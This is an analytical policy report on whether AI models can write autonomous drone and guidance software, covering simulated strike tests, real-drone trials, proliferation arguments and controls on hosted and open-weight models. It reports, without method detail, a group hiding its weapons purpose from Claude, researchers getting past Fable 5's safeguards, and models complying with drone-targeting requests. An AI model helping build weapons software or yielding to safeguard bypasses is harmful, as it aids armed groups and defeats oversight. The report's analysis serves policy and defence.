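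The models did much better in another test, which required software to drop a weight within five metres of a target. Against a stationary, marked target, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 succeeded on nearly every flight, and even Kimi K3 succeeded on 83%. Against a slowly moving target, Kimi K3 succeeded on 53% of flights, well ahead of Sonnet 5 but behind Opus 5's 76%. When the target weaved and there was wind, every model failed except Opus 5, which succeeded on 28% of flights. Groups such as JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, already drop bombs using human pilots, so software adds less to their abilities in this task than in the others tested.

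The third test required a program to fly a route while the simulation interfered with satellite navigation. Without interference, every model except Sonnet 5 could write a program that flew the route. When the satellite signal was cut off near the end of the route, Opus 5's program finished within five metres of the destination on about a third of flights. Kimi K3's program ended more than a hundred metres away whenever there was interference. No model succeeded in the hardest version.

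The Kimi K3 results may be the most relevant to armed groups, because the model is open-weight and its developer cannot cut off their access. It was far behind at hitting a vehicle but fairly close at dropping a weight. Anthropic expects the gap to close eventually. Moonshot has already released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Floor or ceiling

Anthropic's researchers argue that the results are "better interpreted as a floor rather than a ceiling". The models worked without the internet, ready-made solutions, or a person to read the flight data and suggest corrections, all of which a motivated team would have. The researchers think a human partner could have fixed many of the mistakes that held back the weaker models.

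That argument holds for the simulated tasks but is weaker for real weapons. The simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, which made some parts of recognition easier. But their simplicity also made vehicles easier to hide, and real drones can carry better cameras. Crashing a simulated drone also costs nothing, whereas the Yemeni cell had to build a new rocket for each test and a small drone team has to replace each aircraft it loses. Twelve attempts with perfect records of every flight would be a lot for a workshop. The researchers wrote that nothing substitutes for testing with hardware.

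The tests did not measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with AI than without it. Measuring it would require similar teams to attempt the same task with and without a model. A model's 80% success rate does not show how much it would help someone who could already write the program or adapt public software. For a group with no programmer, almost any working program would be a gain, if someone could install it and tell whether it worked.

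Other results in the same post show that a model good at one part of a military task is not necessarily good at another. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were much better than Opus 5 at working out where a photograph was taken, but worse at steering a drone into a vehicle. Someone judging a model by its general reputation could easily overestimate or underestimate its ability to do weapons work.

### Trials on real aircraft

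A few experiments have taken AI-written software out of simulation. In *Project Pilot*, Anthropic worked with the testing company Andon Labs to see whether models could write software for a drone that finds a particular person in an office and follows them. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts and ran 15 models from three developers through simulated versions. For comparison, its staff used coding agents to help write their own solution to each part. Anthropic had no access to the test, which gives the results some independence.

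Newer models generally got further. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched or beat the staff's solution on four of the five parts in at least one of its ten runs, but on average it did so on only three. It was weakest at turning video of the office into a three-dimensional model. On a real drone, it recognised and followed the right person better than the staff's program did, but it could not fly from room to room, and it once mistook a wall for a doorway and flew into it.

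The trial was small, and the drone flew slowly through a single office with few people in it. It compared a model working alone with people working with models, so, like the strike tests, it did not measure what AI adds to unaided people. Still, the models did better at recognising and following a chosen person than at anything else in the trial, which weakens one of a cartel's reasons to prefer a human pilot.

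*Robot builds a robot's brain* (Burke, 2025) reports that an AI model wrote all the code for a drone command platform with minimal human input, and that the platform then worked with a real drone in flight. The platform lets an operator control a drone but does not look for targets, so the paper shows that AI-written code can fly real aircraft but provides no evidence about weapons. Burke, an electrical engineering professor at the University of California, Irvine, had no connection with Anthropic's tests and is better placed than most people to notice errors in such code.

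A reporter without that advantage had a harder time. *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes months of work with chatbots on an autonomous drone that was almost, but not fully, built. Much of the difficulty arose because a chatbot could explain a machine but could not see what the one on the reporter's table was doing. This experience suggests that a lone attacker would struggle to get from code to aircraft, though it proves little about a team with a workshop, and the next generation of models may do better.

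### Whether AI replaces scarce engineers

Shah argues that a shortage of trained people has historically kept non-state groups from getting advanced weapons such as guided rockets, and that commercial AI tools can now overcome it. The Yemeni cell's method supports this argument, since a small group divided work among copies of a model much as a manager divides it among staff, a comparison Anthropic also made. The models were available at any hour, cost far less than engineers, and could not defect or be arrested.

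Anthropic wrote that the people in the weapons cases already understood the hardware and firmware for which they wanted software, and already had access to both. By that account, the cell in Yemen had people who understood rockets but none who could write the software, and Claude replaced the programmers without turning amateurs into missile engineers. Shah's title, which refers to bypassing the expertise barrier, overstates what the case shows.

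Expertise still matters because someone must notice when the model is wrong. CyberScoop made this point about the 2025 spying campaign, in which the attackers could not rely on Claude's results unless skilled people reviewed them. The Yemeni cell had one copy of Claude review another's code, which can catch programming errors but not slightly crooked rocket fins or a sensor that gives false readings when the engine is running. Finding such faults takes test flights and people who can interpret them. Models that write better code will reduce the need for programmers long before the need for testing.

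Materials are another limit, and Anthropic's researchers accept that it will often remain. A language model cannot supply explosives, rocket motors or a steady flow of aircraft. Lyammouri and Milnes thought that a shortage of drones held back the armed groups in the Sahel more than a lack of ability did. Free software would not help such a group much until it had more drones, although terminal guidance might let it waste fewer of them.

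AI models refuse weapons work less often than one might expect. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that models from several developers usually complied when asked to pick out targets in drone pictures, though the company did not test how well they would work in an actual weapon.

Groups between states and lone attackers probably gain most from AI help. A state already has engineers, and models mainly let them work faster. A lone attacker with AI-written software would still lack nearly everything else a weapon requires. An organisation such as Hezbollah or a rich cartel has workshops, money, a supply of aircraft and people who have flown them in combat, and may be short mainly of programmers. A team like the Russian freelancers could help such an organisation even without fighting in a war, by selling it software that it only has to install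 and test. There is no evidence of such a sale in either of Anthropic's cases.

It might be hard to tell whether a group could have written its weapons software without AI. Google's researchers suspected that a language model had written some of the comments in the criminals' version of the Coruna iPhone kit, and investigators might find similar clues in the code from a captured drone. But engineers in ordinary companies now use the same tools, so these clues would not show that the group needed AI.

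## Whether autonomous weapons will spread like leaked hacking tools

Several writers on autonomous weapons regard their spread as inevitable. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The decisive part of an autonomous weapon is its software.
2. Software costs almost nothing to copy.
3. Sooner or later a copy will escape, or somebody will build an equivalent.
4. Anyone who has the software can use it.
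5. Therefore nobody can stop autonomous weapons from spreading.

In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, a 2022 article for the World Economic Forum, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that once somebody adapts a commercial drone's software for killing, the code will inevitably spread worldwide and no practical measure can stop it. To limit the weapons, he urged states to control the aircraft instead, which makes sense only if the software is useless without them.

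*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a paper about AI systems that carry out cyberattacks, makes a similar claim about hacking tools. It cites the leak of the NSA's tools as evidence that powerful software spreads quickly to weaker attackers once it gets out. EternalBlue and Coruna are examples of this. But those tools needed no aircraft, so they support Russell's claim about code while leaving the conclusion about weapons open.

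### How much depends on the software

The same drone may or may not need a pilot depending on its software, but that doesn't mean a lack of software is what holds armed groups back. Pilots flew nearly all the drones these groups have used in attacks so far, and groups in the Sahel seem to lack drones more than the ability to use them.

Russell argued that software matters mainly because it would let a small group launch a swarm. A small group can launch only a few piloted drones, but autonomous drones need no pilots, so the same group could launch thousands. He expected a few home-made autonomous weapons to be not much worse than a few piloted ones. Either kind might raise the death toll of a single atrocity from tens to hundreds, although assassins would benefit from having no radio link to trace. Russell predicted that specialised chips might eventually shrink autonomous weapons to a few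 centimetres across, so that a million would fit in a shipping container. The computers that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drones were ordinary commercial products, far from the specialised chips he described.

The need for pilots does limit how many drones a group can use in an attack. The FLA, Mali's Tuareg separatists, needed 18 pilots to send about 25 drones against Gao. A larger organisation might manage more. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (O'Neill, Cranny-Evans and Ashbridge, 2024), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions a claim that Islamic State sent 70 armed drones against Iraqi forces almost simultaneously in December 2016. That figure may be too high, since the group usually sent about that many in a whole month, and even 70 is far below the numbers that worried Russell.

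### How copies escape and equivalents appear

The earlier cases include only hacking tools that leaked, so they don't show how many stayed secret. RAND's study of a private stockpile of software flaws gives some idea. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), 40% of the flaws were still unknown to the public when RAND published. A careful holder can evidently keep a secret for years. A leak becomes more likely as more people and organisations hold copies, and drone software has many holders, including armies, start-ups and freelancers.

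Secrecy protects exploits better than it protects targeting software. The hard part of making an exploit is usually finding an unnoticed flaw. Once the people in RAND's study had found one, they took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. Targeting software has no equivalent secret. Researchers have openly published much of the work on recognising vehicles in pictures, so a group could build its own version without stealing anything.

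O'Neill and colleagues use cat flaps to show how easy such software can be to build. Hobbyists have built flaps that recognise when a cat is carrying prey and stay locked, and one of them learned to code to do it. The task is easy because the camera doesn't move and mistakes do little harm. In their other example, Ukrainian civilians wrote GIS Arta, a program that chooses which artillery should fire on a reported target, and the army adopted it without help from the defence industry. Language models that write code have since made such software even easier to build.

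Fibre-optic drones also seem to have spread without a leak. Armed groups were showing them off within about a year of the drones' first mass use in war, and nobody has suggested that the groups stole the design.

### A stolen vision kit

The closest publicly known case to a leak of autonomous weapons software is a theft by a Russian espionage group. Anthropic described the theft in its September 2026 misuse report because the group had used Claude in its hacking. The company's findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

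The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and targeted a company that builds military drones. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Such kits normally contain the code and documentation engineers need to build their own programs on a product. The thieves then spent several days reverse-engineering the system, working out how it fitted together, which parts it needed and which suppliers it depended on. They also found details of a product the company hadn't announced.

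The theft is good evidence that such software can leak, though Anthropic did not name the company or say whether the system could choose targets. The report does not mention any weapon built with the kit, or any onward sale. The thieves worked for a state that already builds drones with vision software, so the kit was probably most useful to them for studying a competitor's product. An armed group with the same files would have much less to compare them with.

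Still, government-linked users had Coruna before criminals did, and stolen drone software could spread the same way. The group that stole the drone software also had DarkSword, the leaked iPhone exploit kit, in its toolkit, though Anthropic did not say whether the group used it in those thefts.

The thieves also seem to have wanted more than the code. A list of parts and suppliers helps a manufacturer, or someone who hopes to interrupt a manufacturer's supplies, but nobody needs one to use a stolen exploit.

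### Five points of comparison

The table compares a leaked hacking tool, an armed drone with a pilot, and leaked software that would let a drone choose its own targets.

| | Leaked hacking tool | Piloted drone | Leaked targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | The price of another drone | Almost nothing for the files, full price for each drone |
| Physical carrier | The victim's own device | Drone and explosive | Drone, onboard computer and explosive |
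| Shelf life | Until the victim installs a patch | Until defences improve | No clear end |
| Fit to one platform | Tight, but millions of devices match | Loose, because the pilot adapts | Tight, and drones vary |
| Skill needed | Adapting and delivering code | Building, arming and flying | Building, arming, installing and testing |

The biggest difference between autonomous weapons and leaked hacking tools is that the weapons need a physical carrier, such as a drone. WannaCry's makers did not have to buy any of the more than 200,000 computers it reached. Anyone who wanted to attack 200,000 places with drones would have to buy and arm at least one for each place and launch it within range.

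Targeting software, however, can stay useful longer than the leaked hacking tools did. Patches stopped those tools from working, but no company can issue a patch against targeting software, because it recognizes targets such as trucks by their appearance.

Targeting software would become less useful gradually, and at different speeds in different places. Armies bring in new vehicles and hide old ones. O'Neill and colleagues note that smoke and camouflage can defeat cameras, and that shell fragments damage them. Guns and nets stop a drone whether a person or a program is flying it. Jamming is much less effective against a drone that needs no link to an operator. These defenses have to be in place wherever an attack might come, which costs far more than sending out a software update.

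A stolen copy would also become less effective over time, because a thief who has only the finished files can't easily retrain the model on new pictures, as the original developers can. Buyers of exploits face a similar problem, and Operation Zero, the Russian broker, made part of its payments depend on whether the code still worked.

Targeting software would probably stay effective longest against civilians. An army that learns it is under attack by such software can change how its vehicles look within weeks, but buses and crowds go on looking much the same. A version that no longer works at the front might still work in a city far from the war, so a leak of old targeting software would be more worrying than a leak of an old exploit.

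Hacking tools and drone software both have to match the devices they run on, but this is a smaller problem for hackers. DarkSword worked only on certain versions of iOS, but a great many people had phones running those versions. Drone software has to match the camera, computer and flight controller, and workshops often build drones from whatever parts they can get. A group that standardises on one popular drone could avoid much of this compatibility problem, and language models can help adapt code from one machine to another.

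The software also has to suit the place where it is used. O'Neill and colleagues argue that simple systems could work where terrain, vehicles and uniforms stay the same for years. In Mosul, Islamic State's opponents had only two kinds of tank. They thought small states and armed groups probably could not collect enough pictures to cover every target a weapon might meet. That was a reasonable view in 2024, but the Russian freelancers in Anthropic's report later trained a model on combat footage they had gathered online. It is not known whether the model worked well.

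Autonomy removes the need for piloting skills, which take weeks to learn, but adds the need to test software. Testing may be harder to skip with drones than with hacking tools. Some DarkSword websites had no working exploit, and their owners lost little by the mistake. If a drone misidentifies its target, its owners lose an aircraft, and it may attack the people who launched it.

### What a group needs besides the files

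Research on armed groups suggests that having the software is not always enough to be able to use it. In 2010 the American political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Suicide bombing, for instance, costs little, but Horowitz argued that rigid organisations resist it, and he used a group's age to measure rigidity. Andrea and Mauro Gilli objected, in an exchange published by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, that a group's size is a better measure. The two measures can give different predictions because a young group can be large, as Islamic State was when it built its drone programme.

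Horowitz's later *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine and considers whether commercial development might spread military uses so fast that pioneers gain little from being first. The engine comparison partly supports the inevitability argument, but it also weakens it, because armies could buy engines for years before they worked out how to fight with tanks.

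The best statistical evidence is about ordinary drones. In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, Chávez and Swed studied 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019 and found that ties to other groups were the strongest predictor of having a drone programme. Groups that had Iranian sponsorship, trafficked drugs or attacked more intensively were also more likely to adopt drones. Well-connected groups may be richer or more ambitious, so the ties may not be the cause. If they are, downloading weapon software would be a poor substitute for having allies who can teach a group to use it.

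Capacity can matter less once a product is easy enough to use. In *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, Chávez and Swed describe how only the more capable groups had drones until commercial models improved rapidly around 2013 and many others joined them. Three years later, in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), the Gillis still judged concerns about the spread of drone warfare "significantly exaggerated", partly because drones were difficult to adopt. Hundreds of groups have since attacked with drones, so that judgement has not held up for small aircraft. Autonomous targeting could spread the same way if somebody made it as easy to use as a camera drone. A leaked military program, written for trained engineers, would be much harder to use.

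Islamic State's drone programme shows what an armed group needed before drones were so common. According to *On the Horizon*, the group put the programme under a central committee for military manufacturing and assigned it to a single brigade, which let it standardise munitions. It bought drones and parts through legitimate businesses that served as fronts, and it held territory where it could experiment with little interference. Its propaganda then spread its methods around the world. Other groups copied them, but many lagged because they lacked resources, and several years later most had not advanced much beyond Islamic State's level.

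Gartenstein-Ross, Jones and Shear, in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, likewise attribute the adoption of new technologies to a group's ability to learn as an organisation. Much of that learning happens in wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that conflict zones spread tacit knowledge that open-source AI can't supply, such as how a technology behaves under fire and how to fit it into existing tactics. They add that so far only human skill has spread this way, not knowledge of AI. Even the spread of human skill is sometimes hard to trace. By their figures, cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, well before the reports of cartel members training in Ukraine, so the cartels must have learned a good deal elsewhere.

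### RUSI's three classes

O'Neill and colleagues also call the proliferation of autonomous weapons inevitable, but they break the prediction down by type of weapon.

| Class | Examples | Likelihood of spreading | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homemade ("minimum viable product") | Commercial drones with open-source software | Very high | Low in small numbers, medium overall |
| Military off the shelf | Finished weapons that states and companies sell | High, slightly below homemade | Higher, especially in large numbers |
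| Boutique | Advanced uncrewed combat aircraft | Low beyond the richest states | Highest |

The argument that autonomous weapons will inevitably spread fits homemade weapons best, and these do the least damage individually. O'Neill and colleagues consider them fragile and do not expect them to transform a war between modern armies, though they warn that someone could use one for an assassination or an isolated atrocity. Boutique weapons cost billions of dollars to develop, and stolen software would be of little use to a group that couldn't build the aircraft. The few states that have these weapons also want to keep them to themselves.

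Military off-the-shelf weapons mostly spread by sale or gift. Israel's radar-hunting Harpy is in service with Azerbaijan, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. The main worry about armed groups is that a state such as Iran, which already equips the Houthis, will supply them. A group supplied this way doesn't need leaked software or a programmer. O'Neill and colleagues also expected the war in Ukraine to speed up the copying of captured weapons, but capture has played only a small documented part so far.

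Their prediction holds only if the new weapon has what they call an adoption advantage, meaning an edge over what is already available. It must be cheaper than people or existing weapons in the same role and at least as effective. It must also be easy enough to develop and use that the effort doesn't outweigh the gain.

These tests are hard to pass in many roles. Russian artillery in Ukraine could land accurate fire within five minutes of a drone spotting a target. Loading, aiming and the shell's flight took up much of that time, so automating the decision would save little. An armed group has a lower threshold than an army, though, since it has fewer good weapons and may be fighting for survival.

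"Inevitable" is therefore a weaker claim than it seems. O'Neill and colleagues use a broad definition that doesn't require a weapon to tell one target from another, so some of the spread they predict had already happened. Their literature review ended in April 2023, and they interviewed only three experts. The attack in Zaporizhzhia and AI agents that write weapons software both came later, and they make the "very high" rating for homemade weapons more convincing. They are weaker evidence that armed groups would find the weapons worth having.

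### What a leak would save

A calculation with invented figures shows who would gain most from leaked software. Suppose writing targeting software from scratch costs $5 million, adapting a leaked copy to a particular drone costs $50,000, and each drone costs $1,000. A group that buys N drones then pays $5,000,000 + $1,000 × N if it writes the software itself, and $50,000 + $1,000 × N if it uses the leak.

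| Drones | Writing the software | Using a leaked copy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5.1 million | $150,000 | 97% |
| 1,000 | $6 million | $1.05 million | 83% |
| 10,000 | $15 million | $10.05 million | 33% |

The leak saves a buyer $4.95 million regardless of how many drones they buy. That is nearly the whole bill for 100 drones, but a buyer of 10,000 still has to spend $10 million on aircraft. Software and hardware cost the same at 5,000 drones, and hardware costs more above that number.

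On these figures, a leak helps groups with small budgets most. A group with $200,000 could not afford to write the software, but with a leaked copy it could field 150 drones. A group with $10 million could field 5,000 drones if it wrote the software itself and 9,950 if it used a leaked copy. A state that spent $1 billion would get only about half a percent more drones.

Leaks would matter less if the software became cheaper to re-create. If AI tools cut the cost of writing it to $500,000, a leak would save a group $450,000 of the $600,000 it would otherwise pay for 100 drones. Guarding the original files would then achieve less, because more groups could afford to write their own software.

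The model leaves out several costs. The price of a drone doesn't include an explosive, which may be the hardest part to get. The $50,000 for integration assumes that the integration succeeds, and the total leaves out test aircraft and any later work when targets or defences change. A poor copy might also miss more often, so its owner would need two or three drones for every one a better program would use.

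The price per drone would also vary. Bulk buyers may get discounts, but a large order can also run into export controls or attract police attention. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that an armed group could buy, convert and prepare very large numbers of drones without leaving significant traces. Even if software replaces the pilots, ten thousand drones still need storage, transport and people to launch them, so the cost of a swarm probably rises faster than in the table.

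The comparison may be the wrong one for a small group, because few groups that want 100 drones would consider spending $5 million on software. Their realistic alternative is to train pilots. A hundred piloted drones at the same price would cost $100,000 plus the training, so the leaked software would have to be worth an extra $50,000 for getting through jamming or keeping pilots alive. Where there is little jamming and plenty of recruits, a group with the files might still prefer to use pilots.

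## Controls on AI models and their weights

A developer or government can try to control an AI model by controlling the service people use to reach it, by controlling the file that holds its weights, or by leaving material it should not learn out of its training data. The options depend mostly on who has the file.

### Hosted models

The large American developers have usage policies, which customers accept when they sign up, that generally forbid using the models to develop weapons. A policy gives the company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't stop anyone from asking for help. Companies also train their models to decline dangerous requests, with uneven results, as Vals AI's test on drone pictures showed.

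The next safeguard is a filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters the company uses against hacking. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check a conversation as it happens and stop the main model from answering if a request or reply looks dangerous. They block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones and, as a safety margin, some that are probably harmless. If a user fools the classifier slightly, the model will most likely do something inside that margin, where little harm can result. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model, knowing that users would find the extra refusals frustrating. It also thinks that making any model completely resistant to such tricks is probably impossible.

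Requests for help with weapons engineering are harder to filter than requests for help with hacking. A request to find flaws in a program is recognisably about security, but much of the software in a guided weapon has ordinary uses. Code that keeps a camera centred on a cyclist for a sports film does much the same job as code that keeps it centred on a truck. Surveyors and rescue teams want aircraft that can hold a route when satellite signals are poor, and university clubs want rockets that fly straight. The difference lies in the user's purpose, which may never appear in the conversation, as when the cell in Yemen hid its purpose from Claude.

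A filter would also produce mostly false alarms, because weapons requests are rare. Suppose a company receives a million requests a day about robotics and flight software, and a hundred come from people building weapons. A classifier that catches 99% of the weapons requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 99 weapons requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one flagged request in a hundred would be a real case. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that to about one in eleven. A wide safety margin would make the problem worse by refusing help to many of the engineers and students who use these models most.

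A company can learn more from an account's history than from a single request. Flight code means little by itself but much more alongside combat footage and a file of enemy vehicles. Such reviews take time, and the user can keep using the model until somebody acts, which may have taken months in the case of the Russian swarm team.

Companies can also check who their users are, but region checks did not stop the swarm team from using Claude. In June 2026 Anthropic admitted it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Its strictest check is to choose customers individually. It released Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Individual selection is probably the best protection available, but a company can't vet millions of ordinary customers this way.

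Banning a user stops further help from the model, but the user keeps any code already saved, such as the Yemeni cell's simulation toolkit, and anything they learned. Bans still matter because weapons work rarely ends when the first program is finished. A group that loses access after a failed test has to find the fault by itself or start again with another model.

Blocking one model is less useful when other models can do the same thing. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. The company now proposes to grade such failures partly by how much they let a user do beyond what available tools already allow. By that measure, a safeguard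 against software that drops a weight on a parked target would be less useful than one against software that hits a moving vehicle, because Kimi K3 already does the first fairly well.

### Guarding closed weights

All these safeguards work only if the weights stay on the company's computers, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identified 38 ways attackers might obtain weights. It defined five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues judged that companies could not yet reach the top level and would need government help to do so.

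The best-known leak of a large language model did not take much skill. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Because Meta had shared the file with many people outside the company, the case illustrates the risks of limited release more than the risk of break-ins. The sale of Trenchant's hacking tools is a more relevant warning for companies that keep their files in-house, since the thief had legitimate access.

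The size of the largest models gives them some protection against theft. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file would take up about 2.8 terabytes, and a thief would need data-centre equipment to run it at a useful speed. A drone's vision model with five million weights would fit in five megabytes, about the size of a phone photograph.

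An armed group has little reason to steal a closed model when it can download an open-weight one that is only months behind. A state has more reason to steal one, and more means. The proliferation danger is therefore that a state will steal a closed model and resell it, as seems to have happened with some of the iPhone exploits.

### The 2025 rule on weights

Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending them to AI model weights. A BIS official named "use in weapons systems" among the dangers the rule would counter.

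The BIS rule, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, mostly concerned advanced chips. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies had easy access, countries under American arms embargoes had almost none, and the rest faced limits on the computing power they could import. According to the abstract in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, the new control on weights applied to certain advanced closed-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski put the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations during training.

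Companies never had to comply with the rule's main obligations. GAO, Congress's audit office, gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced by press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Commerce said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. A new rule formally removed most of it, including the category for weights, on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) describes the new rule as covering remote access to chips and servers, so it does not replace the control on weights.

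Even if fully enforced, the rule would have done little about armed groups. It did not apply to weights that anyone could already download, and its threshold was far above any model a drone carries. The cell in Yemen used Claude through a hosted service and never received the model's weights.

### The letters of June 2026

The Trump administration later went further than the rule it had dropped, but only for one company. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of powerful models before release. Ten days later Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including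 its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

The letter followed the Amazon researchers' finding, and the government was concerned about hacking, not guided weapons. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

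Nobody outside the government has reported Commerce granting an ordinary licence. On 26 June, Commerce sent a second letter that exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press reports that the exemption applied to a list of specific entities. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5.

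Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It came back with an additional classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming work more often. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other organisations could have Mythos 5.

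Commerce's legal position is less settled. The letter relied on both a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds to require licences for every foreign person worldwide. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

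Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have meant to control, and controlling each would affect weapons work very differently. A control on weights would restrict transfers of the file and access by the company's foreign staff, but it would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. A control on dangerous outputs would cover the code that a cell like the one in Yemen was asking for, but the company would first have to recognise it. A control on all foreign access would cut off such a cell along with every legitimate foreign customer. The letter, as Anthropic described it, imposed this third control.

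### What critics said

Much of the criticism concerned how the government acted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out that Commerce had not published the order or its reasons, or explained why it singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wrote that the United States had no standard process for judging a model's risks and no proportionate remedy when officials found a problem. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly pointed to the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law. R Street, a free-market think tank, objected that every model has flaws that need patching and asked whether the government could now shut a model down whenever someone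 reported one.

Others thought the letter would push foreign customers towards models that no government can turn off. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, noted that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the letter and advertised its borderless access. They also cited a rise in Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise probably came before June, and OpenRouter's customers already compare models, so the figure is weak evidence of the letter's effect. CEPA argued that open models attract users because no country can suddenly ban them.

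This criticism matters for weapons because a hosted model's safeguards no longer apply to customers who leave it. If a control on hosted models moves many users to open weights, misuse may become harder to detect. Graylin and Rosenwasser do accept that the worry behind the letter was reasonable, since a model with strong hacking abilities and broken safeguards could help a hostile actor.

The government kept its influence after lifting the requirement. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) doubts that the June review is voluntary, because it is backed by the threat of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government had not published its framework for reviewing models as of 13 October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A framework that focuses on hacking might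 pass a model that is unusually good at writing guidance software.

### Open weights

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. The developer can correct the next version, and websites can remove the file, but neither step changes the copies that people already have. Anyone with the hardware to run an old copy can keep using it to write the same code.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying they benefit companies in many sectors, partly by lowering their AI bills (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Open weights also let a hospital or ministry keep its data on its own machines, and let researchers study a model without the developer's permission. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to smaller countries as insurance after the events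 of June, although they warn that China could restrict its companies' future models too.

The case for limits is that no one can control a model after its release. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking abilities. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. On a simulated company network it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It never reached the most serious outcome in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best closed models did so in about half. The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison measures ability and not what a customer would get. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap is real but narrowing.

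When open-weight models are used to write weapons software, the loss of visibility may matter more than the gain in ability. The public knows about the Yemeni cell because the cell used a company's service and the company was monitoring it. If its members had run an open-weight model on their own computers, their work might have gone unnoticed until they fired a rocket. A group that switched to such a model now would get worse code, judging by Kimi K3's low scores in Anthropic's strike test, but it would also escape bans and investigators.

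These losses are hard to weigh against the benefits, because many people gain a little from release and a few might do a great deal of harm. Published weights can't be recalled, which is a reason to test a model before publishing them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two governments' assessment came out on 23 July. A longer gap would let a developer see how people misuse the hosted version and decide what to change before releasing the weights. The delay would inconvenience customers, but much less than never releasing the weights.

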